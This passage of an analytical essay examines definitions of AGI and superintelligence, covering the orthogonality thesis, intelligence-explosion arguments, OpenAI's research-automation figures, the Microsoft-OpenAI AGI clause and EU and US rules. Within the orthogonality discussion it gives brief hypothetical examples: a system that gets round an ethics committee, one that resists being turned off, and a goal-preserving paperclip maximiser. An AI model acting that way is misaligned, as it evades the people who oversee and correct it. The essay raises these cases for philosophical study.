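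OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The company announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

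AI solved these problems after whole research fields had failed to, but it is less clear that it passed DeepMind's threshold even on them. Three hundred specialists working only on local smoothing since 1991 would have put in about 10,500 years of work, roughly a twentieth of what 20,000 experts could do in a decade. Few people may have been trying to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because many results in computer science assumed it was true. A larger and better coordinated effort might have succeeded in both cases.

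The definitions also require breadth, and two mathematical results are little evidence of that. A proof checker can verify a model's proof, but no comparable check exists for running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. Genewein and colleagues report that current models still have clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. The models behind the proofs are broader than AlphaFold, since they can attempt almost any task that involves text. Their abilities are uneven, but the strongest exceed what an entire field had achieved. That is enough to call them superhuman at some mathematics, but not superintelligent under any definition in the table.

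### Consciousness and autonomy

None of these definitions requires consciousness. Bostrom explicitly left open whether a superintelligence would have subjective experiences and whether it would be a computer, a network of computers or living brain tissue.

Genewein and colleagues don't make autonomy part of their definition of superintelligence. They describe "oracles", which could answer questions at a superintelligent level without pursuing goals of their own. However, they expect commercial pressure towards more autonomous systems, because human supervision is slow and expensive. They also warn that an oracle can influence the world through its answers. For example, one that had learned to make accurate predictions might have an incentive to steer people towards asking questions with more predictable answers.

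However, running a company is a task of human interest, and a system that only answered questions could not do it. If "virtually all tasks" is meant literally, a superintelligence must be able to carry out long projects when asked, though it need not choose them itself.

### What a superintelligence could not do

A superintelligence would not know everything, because intelligence cannot replace missing evidence. Measurements also have limited precision, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict a system as complex as the weather.

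A superintelligence would not be omnipotent. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter may be physically impossible to make. Light takes about 0.067 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, which would feel like more than eighteen hours to a mind a million times as fast as a person's. Minds that fast would have to be close together to work as a team.

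The physical limits on computing are far above human level. Bremermann's limit, which follows from quantum mechanics and relativity, allows about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of matter. Bostrom's upper estimate for the human brain was 10¹⁷ operations per second. Physics therefore gives no reason to expect machines to stop near human ability, though engineers may never get close to the limit.

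Logic imposes other limits. No program, including a superintelligence running on a computer, can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. No computer can run AIXI, the theoretical endpoint of Legg and Hutter's scale. But some apparent limits are only conjectures. In September 2026, a careful list of what no computer could do might have included solving 3-SAT in less than exponential time, but that conjecture has since been refuted. A subexponential algorithm can still be too slow to use, and whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, which is the P versus NP problem, is still unknown.

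Even a proven limit may matter little in practice, because it often applies only to exact answers or to the worst cases. Genewein and colleagues give the example of chess, where even a superintelligence could not achieve provably perfect play, yet ordinary programs already beat every human. For the same reason, they say, the known limits do not settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a complete human brain.

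## Two arguments that turn on the meaning of intelligence

The definitions of superintelligence do not specify what such a system would want or how it would come to exist. Two arguments central to the debate about AI risk address these questions. The first is for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone would not make a machine benevolent. The second is that machines more intelligent than people would build even more intelligent machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Both arguments have premises that are plausible in one sense of "intelligence" and doubtful in another.

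### Any intelligence with any goal

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the orthogonality thesis and argued for it. It concerns final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, as opposed to instrumental goals, which it pursues as means to something else. One of his examples is an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The argument is short:

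1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.
2. An agent can use this skill in pursuit of any final goal.
3. So more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

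The argument depends mainly on its first premise. Bostrom discusses a man invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pains unless they fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner, which is all Bostrom means by intelligent. There may also be moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, but an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty full understanding requires.

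Bostrom's thesis doesn't fit every goal-based definition of intelligence. An agent that doesn't care about rewards scores badly on Legg and Hutter's measure however well it plans, so only agents with certain goals can score highly. Yudkowsky's measure, optimisation power, fits the thesis better because it ranks outcomes by the agent's own preferences. If intelligence means optimisation power, the second premise is true almost by definition.

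If intelligence is efficient learning, the thesis still looks right. A fast learner might be able to predict an ethics committee's decisions after reading ten of them, and could use this ability either to obey the committee or to get round it. Some systems also learn their goals. A better learner would need fewer examples to do this, but which goals it learned would depend on the examples.

If intelligence is a profile of abilities, whether the thesis holds depends on which abilities are included. None of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues test concerns a system's goals, so a system with any goal could score full marks. But Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence included general wisdom, and a wise agent arguably wouldn't spend eternity counting sand. If the profile includes wisdom that rules out such goals, the thesis is false. Even so, a machine with every ability except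 wisdom could be just as hard to stop, even if nobody called it superintelligent.

### One word in two premises

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction, depends on using "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. People could realistically create a superintelligent AI, and it would be out of their control.
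2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They think each premise is true, but only in its own sense of "intelligence". The first premise is about general intelligence, which is like a person's but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching given goals. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation.

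They also don't think that using one sense throughout would save the argument. If both premises concern general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them for moral reasons, so a system that greatly surpassed people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. DeepMind's program AlphaGo is superhuman at the board game Go but threatens nobody, because it can't consider anything beyond the board. A dangerous version would have to realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can take such a wide view wouldn't also ask whether winning at Go is worthwhile. People who warn about AI seem to assume that such a system could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but couldn't recognise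 that some things are more important than winning, a distinction Müller and Cannon find arbitrary.

### Understanding moral reasons without caring about them

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could consider any thought a person can, but argues that it need not accept the thought. For example, greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad as long as the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the machine can correctly work out that killing everyone is bad and still not care.

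The second half of this reply is more convincing than the first. A machine that learned the word "bad" from people would probably understand it as people do, rather than taking it to mean "bad at Go", but it could understand the word without caring whether its actions were bad. A fraudster may know exactly why his victims think fraud is wrong, and he needs to know this to keep their trust. A system could likewise have the full range of human abilities, including moral reasoning, and use that reasoning only to predict people.

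Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply and connect it to a dispute between Kant and Hume. Kant thought that better insight into what is right brings a stronger motivation to do it, and Hume denied this. Müller and Cannon also ask whether a superintelligence with no motivation would be a danger at all. But the reply only requires that moral reasons don't motivate the machine, which can still have other goals, such as winning at Go.

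Reflection might even protect a goal. Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by the standard it already has, which is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine changes its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. Changing its goal would then be the best way for the first machine to maximize paperclips.

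Häggström admits that this defence is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. People don't obviously have one. They have many conflicting goals, and reflection often changes the balance between them. The same might happen in a machine that learned its goals from human examples.

His defence would also fail if three disputed claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that such an agent must act on them once it knows them. Even then, if pleasure were the only good, a perfectly moral superintelligence might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever produced the most pleasure.

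Müller and Cannon are right that defining intelligence as planning skill can't show what a generally intelligent system would want. However, the second premise, the orthogonality thesis, is also plausible for general intelligence, provided that moral understanding doesn't compel action. In that case, intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, which is enough to rebut the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be kind.

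Bostrom presents the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is logically possible, so it doesn't show that bad goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend this modest claim and then replace it with a stronger one about the AI that engineers will build. Estimating the risk requires evidence about how training shapes goals and whether people could correct a mistake. Häggström puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10 per cent, but he defends that figure in a separate book and doesn't derive it from orthogonality.

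### From Good's argument to Chalmers's

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

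The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs more support. Chalmers (2010) provides part of it in *The Singularity*, arguing that if people designed the first such machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design one better than itself. Even so, each improvement might be smaller than the last.

Chalmers therefore restates the argument using three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he suggests might be as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

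1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop, prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

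The second premise assumes that engineers can improve whatever method first produces AI. This isn't true of every method. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't produce geniuses by getting better at conceiving children. Chalmers expects, however, that engineers could improve a learning algorithm.

The third premise relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as they were at the start. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the total gain never reaches 22 per cent.

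### Does "more intelligent" mean "better at designing AI"?

These percentages only make sense on a suitable scale. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled version on which it fails. For example, intelligence that doubles every generation on one scale rises by a constant amount on a logarithmic scale. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that roughly match people's intuitions about intelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) mentions a claim that the intelligence of machines grew by a factor of thirty-three million in fifty years, equivalent to doubling every two years. Thorstad reasonably asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for this to be both true and useful to the argument.

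Legg and Hutter's scale causes two difficulties. First, it has a maximum, the score of the ideal agent AIXI. Thorstad quotes two advocates of an intelligence explosion who expect machines at least 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as people, which is impossible on this scale if people already score more than a hundredth of AIXI's score. Second, the scale gives very little weight to designing an AI because the task is complicated. An agent could greatly raise its score by doing better in simple environments without getting better at designing AI.

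An ability profile fits the argument even less well. Hendrycks and colleagues' scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't distinguish AI+ from AI++. Below that level, some gains would help with research and others wouldn't. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, and it would probably be a better researcher if it could remember last week's experiments. Gaining the four points it lacks in hearing would make little difference.

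Learning efficiency is the most promising of the three senses, because research consists largely of learning things that nobody can teach. A system that learned more from each experiment would need fewer experiments. But good learners have less room to improve. A system that needs a thousand experiments to settle a question might get by with ten, but there is little left to gain once it needs only two. Efficiency at one kind of learning also may not carry over to another. Learning the rules of a small game in a few moves, which ARC-AGI-3 tests, is not obviously the same skill as finding out why a training run failed.

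"More intelligent" doesn't have to mean "better at designing AI". Good's definition guarantees the connection only by requiring a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, including design, so a machine that was superhuman at everything except design wouldn't qualify.

Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It needs two abilities, G and H, and three premises:

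1. G amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it still.
2. People can create systems with more G than people have.
3. A large enough increase in G always makes possible some further increase in H, an ability that people care about.

If nothing interferes, G will explode and H will rise with it. Chalmers suggests that G could be programming ability and H some specific kind of reasoning. This is the better argument because researchers can test each premise without agreeing on what intelligence is. The theorem that processing cannot add information does not undermine this argument, because engineers can test each new system on problems whose answers can be checked independently.

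### Research ability as several quantities

The natural candidate for G is the ability to do AI research, and companies have begun to measure it. OpenAI published figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that between August and mid-October its agents succeeded without human help at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

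The gap between the two rates is evidence that research involves several abilities rather than one, but it isn't proof. Writing serving code may be harder for people as well as machines, and a single underlying ability could raise both rates together. The evidence would be stronger if some models improved at one task but not the other. Either way, averaging the two rates would hide which tasks an agent can be trusted to do.

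Agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks. In October, they finished 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. But EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increases may not be due to improved ability alone.

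The unevenness matters because a new model requires every stage of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI divides research into six phases, from choosing directions to communicating findings. Between January and August, agents did more and more of the technical work, but they rarely did high-level planning. Suppose a project takes people ten weeks, including one week of monitoring. Even agents that monitored perfectly and instantly would shorten the project by only a tenth. The G in the argument must therefore be the ability to complete the whole cycle. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

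### How fast could it grow?

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes how fast their intelligence would grow. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Accelerating growth like this rarely lasts. For example, a famous projection from 1960 extended the accelerating growth of the world's population, which would have become infinite by 2026.

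He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort rose eighteenfold.

The chip example weakens the explosion argument less than it seems to. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that period, so each took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. In an explosion, better AI would supply more research. Suppose each doubling of AI's research ability also took 14 per cent more research than the one before, but doubled the amount of research done per year. Each doubling would then take 57 per cent as long as the last. If the first took a year, all the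 rest would follow within another year and a half, unless something else ran out.

If each doubling in ability raised the amount of research by only 10 per cent, the doublings would get slower instead. This could easily happen if progress depended on computing power for experiments, or on people choosing what to try next. The explosion therefore depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. AI may not follow the same pattern as chips. OpenAI's success rates don't show whether research will grow fast enough, because they measure how many tasks agents complete, not how much sooner the next model arrives.

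Thorstad's criticism is strong against confident predictions that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude. It is weaker against the version of the argument without "intelligence", which can be limited to a modest number of generations. That version holds as a conditional claim. If AI systems can carry out the whole research cycle, and each generation adds research faster than new ideas become harder to find, then ability at AI research will accelerate until one of these conditions fails. Showing that other abilities would rise too requires separate evidence of a link, which Chalmers suggests is easier to believe in for scientific ability than for happiness.

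## Whether to define the terms, replace them or drop them

Chalmers could remove the word "intelligence" from his argument because the rest of the argument didn't depend on it. A word is harder to remove from a contract or a law, where it determines who gets paid or who must follow a rule.

### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The arrangement's only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's charter, and two companies with opposite interests were unlikely to agree on when a system met it.

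A later agreement apparently set a financial threshold for AGI. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given its investors. They described an agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

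The profit condition makes sense as protection for investors, who would lose their rights only once OpenAI could pay them in full. It is a poor measure of general intelligence, because profit depends on prices and competitors as well as ability. A system that could do almost any job might fail the condition because a rival sold an equally good system for less. The condition was also less exact than its round figure makes it seem, because it concerned what the systems could earn. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so somebody would have had to estimate future earnings.

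Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure for declaring AGI in October 2025. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it (Microsoft, 2025). Several rights depended on the outcome until April 2026, when the companies changed the terms again.

| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
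| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell access to its models | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with some exceptions | On any company's cloud |

The 2025 terms gave OpenAI a reason to want AGI declared early and Microsoft a reason to want it declared late. A panel could have corrected for that bias, but its members would still have needed a criterion. The companies said in February 2026 that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed.

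Under the April terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether it had reached AGI. Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman confirmed this at the Astra briefing in September, according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

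### Europe's general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models" rather than AGI. These are models that show "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. The definition doesn't require human-level ability, so regulators can apply it without deciding whether a model is as intelligent as a person. But "significant", "competently" and "wide" are as vague as the wording of OpenAI's charter.

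In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that made the definition easier to apply. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The rule has exceptions. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech doesn't count, because its abilities are too narrow.

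The Act itself sets a second threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The law presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer must meet further duties, such as testing the model for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach the threshold in about a month. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

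A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. However, computation is an input, and the amount needed for a given level of ability changes. If better methods halved that amount each year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take only a quarter as many in 2026, well below the threshold.

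### "Super Intelligence" by order

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and other documents. He had first asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" received 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

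The order gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law: a machine-based system that can pursue objectives people set by making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter would seem to qualify, because it predicts which emails its user doesn't want. The definition is about as exact as the statute's, but it falls well short of Carnap's requirement of similarity, because it covers systems, such as spam filters, that don't concern people who worry about superintelligence.

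The legal effect is small so far. The law firm Wiley notes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The firm also warns of complications if federal terms come to differ from those in state laws and international standards. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the statute, so the scope of the law could still change.

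The name change has already caused some confusion. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" in science, although half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for large language models that had reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". If he is right, a federal agency and a congressional committee could use "SI" for very different sets of machines.

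### What forecasters are forecasting

People plan around forecasts even though they aren't binding, and a predicted date is useful only if readers know which event it refers to. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave two median dates, now mainly of historical interest: 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could do so in every occupation. Both dates refer to what machines could do, whether or not employers chose to use them.

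An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. Machines should then be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task, yet the survey's median forecast for occupations was later. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no one had to reconcile the answers. They may have pictured separate chores when they read "task" and a whole working life when they read "occupation". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also reports that the survey gave a 10 per cent chance of machines being able to do every task by 2027.

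The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast two different events in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. The first was the arrival of AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. All the forecasters who wrote the update thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. The second was the arrival of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, and they gave this a 35 to 65 per cent chance of happening before 2028.

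The first event concerns a single profession, and a company could check for it by seeing whether its research slows down when its best researchers stop contributing. Checking for the second requires a list of tasks and a decision about how many exceptions "virtually all" allows. The two events are more clearly distinct than those in the 2023 survey. Someone who doubts there will be an intelligence explosion could consistently expect the first event next year and the second decades later.

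### One public definition

One response to these problems is to agree on a single definition and publish it. Morris and colleagues wanted their levels of AGI to provide a common language for comparing models and assessing risks. "Definitional alignment before capability alignment" goes further, arguing that when a regulation or contract depends on the term, nobody can settle the case until someone has defined the category, and that it matters who defines it. A company's own definition is suspect in the same way as a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The paper therefore argues that public institutions should be able to challenge, certify and revise the definitions they rely on, though it questions whether any one definition is uniquely correct.

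The AGI clause supports the concern about who decides. Until October 2025, the company that stood to gain from declaring AGI was the one entitled to declare it, under a definition the public couldn't read. Publishing the definition and naming an independent judge would have improved the clause.

People don't all need to use the same definition, because an explication serves a stated purpose and purposes can conflict. OpenAI's investors needed an event that would come after they had made their money. European regulators need one they can identify before a model reaches the public, so a profit of $100 billion would come far too late for them. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have come too early for the investors, since outside estimates put GPT-4 above that figure in 2023. Two documents can use different definitions without causing confusion if they also use different terms, as the AI Act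 does by avoiding "AGI".

### Naming capabilities and effects instead

Another response is to replace the words with whatever the speaker cares about. A law could apply to any model that can find and exploit software flaws without help. A forecaster could ask when agents will complete 90% of the four-hour research tasks that OpenAI now measures. A contract could refer to an effect, such as revenue, regardless of what kind of system produced it. One provision of the 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI did something similar by allowing OpenAI to release the weights of models that met certain "capability criteria".

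*What is intelligence?* (Vastola, 2025) gives reasons to favour this approach, although Vastola wants to keep the word. He sees no good place to draw a line between intelligent and unintelligent systems and asks how a line would help. Even winning a video game, which seems all-or-nothing, can be measured by degree, for example by how many levels a player can complete. He also quotes an analogy from the physicist Max Tegmark. Nobody would accept an "athletic quotient" that claimed to predict the gold medallist in every Olympic sport, because weightlifting and gymnastics need different bodies. Similarly, someone hiring a translator learns more from a translation test than from a single score for intelligence.

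However, a law that lists dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out software attacks or making biological weapons, can leave out one that nobody thought of. Several moderate abilities may also be dangerous together. A system that can write fairly persuasive emails, find common software flaws and follow a plan for up to a week might be able to rob a bank. European lawmakers partly avoided this problem by regulating general-purpose models as a class, whatever people use them for.

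Defining a specific capability also requires a threshold, a comparison group and rules about tools, but these are easier to agree on for one ability than for intelligence as a whole. This advantage depends on naming the ability itself. "Superhuman adaptable intelligence", which Goldfeder and colleagues proposed to replace AGI, is still a broad label and leaves most of the same choices open.

### Dropping the word

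In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the problem is worse than imprecision. They call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and argue that people define it to suit their finances or their ideology, as with the $100 billion threshold. They say the term makes a program that is good at predicting words sound able to fix public services or the climate, and that it helped to justify both the Stargate data-centre project and a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. They advise anyone who hears talk of AGI to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to cover up.

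The contract's history is good evidence that money shapes definitions, and Hanna and Bender's advice is useful whenever someone sells AGI without defining it. But a definition can suit its author and still be testable. Chollet's company has an interest in his tests, yet anyone can check how many actions a model needed to finish a game. Hanna and Bender's description of chatbots as proficient at one thing is also weak, because training a model to predict words doesn't limit it to that skill. In the year after their article appeared, language models improved at mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games, whether or not the models are called AGI.

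Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means calling it desirable, so anyone who defines the word has to decide which abilities are valuable. OpenAI's charter, for example, treats paid work as more important than unpaid work. Mustafa Suleyman has proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months, which rewards commercial skill. Steve Wozniak's test requires a machine to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee, which takes the physical skill that Morris and colleagues left out.

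Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard these values as a flaw. They think people can legitimately disagree about them, as they do about essentially contested concepts such as democracy. They object when companies present the choice as purely technical, and propose stating the values openly and letting more people help choose them.

This is a better criticism than saying that the word is empty, because it explains why the definitions differ while allowing that whether something meets each one can have a correct answer. Health is another of their examples of a thick concept. Doctors rely partly on values when they decide how high blood pressure must be to count as a disease, since they have to weigh the harm of a stroke against the nuisance of taking pills. Once they have chosen a number, whether a patient exceeds it is a matter of fact. The same applies to an AGI score based on ten domains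 and to any list of named capabilities. A legislator who includes cyberattacks and leaves out flattery has made a judgment about which harms matter, so replacing the word with a list doesn't remove the values.

### Can a field do without definitions?

Researchers may not need any of these remedies for their own work. Vastola reports an argument by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who compares AI to early aviation. Between 1903 and 1905, the Wright brothers went from flights of a few hundred feet to flights of many miles. People could argue about whether such clumsy machines really flew, but the brothers never needed to define flight, and a definition probably wouldn't have helped. Similarly, people can see that AI models are improving without defining intelligence. Vastola finds this reasonable but thinks a rough working definition still helps researchers separate questions they can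 investigate from ones they can't.

The comparison also supports naming capabilities. The Wrights had no definition of flight, but they could measure how far each machine flew and how long it stayed in the air. Definitions became necessary when governments began to regulate flying. A 1919 international convention defined aircraft as all machines that can get support in the atmosphere from the reactions of the air. Engineers later built hovercraft, which ride on a cushion of air just above the ground, and in 1967 the International Civil Aviation Organization reworded the definition to exclude them. The rough definition had worked for almost fifty years before a hard case made a change necessary.

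The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a similar point in June 2026 by comparing the pursuit of AGI to a road trip, on which the vagueness of the destination matters only as you get near. Someone driving from London to "somewhere in the Highlands" can follow the same road north for hours before choosing a village. This is a good reason for researchers not to spend years on definitions while the next step is the same under every plausible one. The argument is weaker now that current systems qualify as AGI under some definitions but not others.

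It also works less well for contracts. In 2019, Microsoft had to decide how much to pay for rights that would end with AGI, however distant AGI was, and the vaguer that condition was, the harder the rights were to value. The two companies could eventually drop the word because a date and a cap met their needs.

In a ban on superintelligence, the term has no such simple substitute. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported a proposed ban in September, and Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban again in December. A ban using the executive order's definition would cover spam filters, while one using Genewein and colleagues' definition would require a comparison with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, which no one could make until the forbidden system existed. To prevent such a system from being built, lawmakers need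 a sign they can check beforehand, such as the computation planned for its training or the abilities of the model before it. A rule based on any such sign will sometimes stop a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, so lawmakers also have to decide which error they would rather risk.
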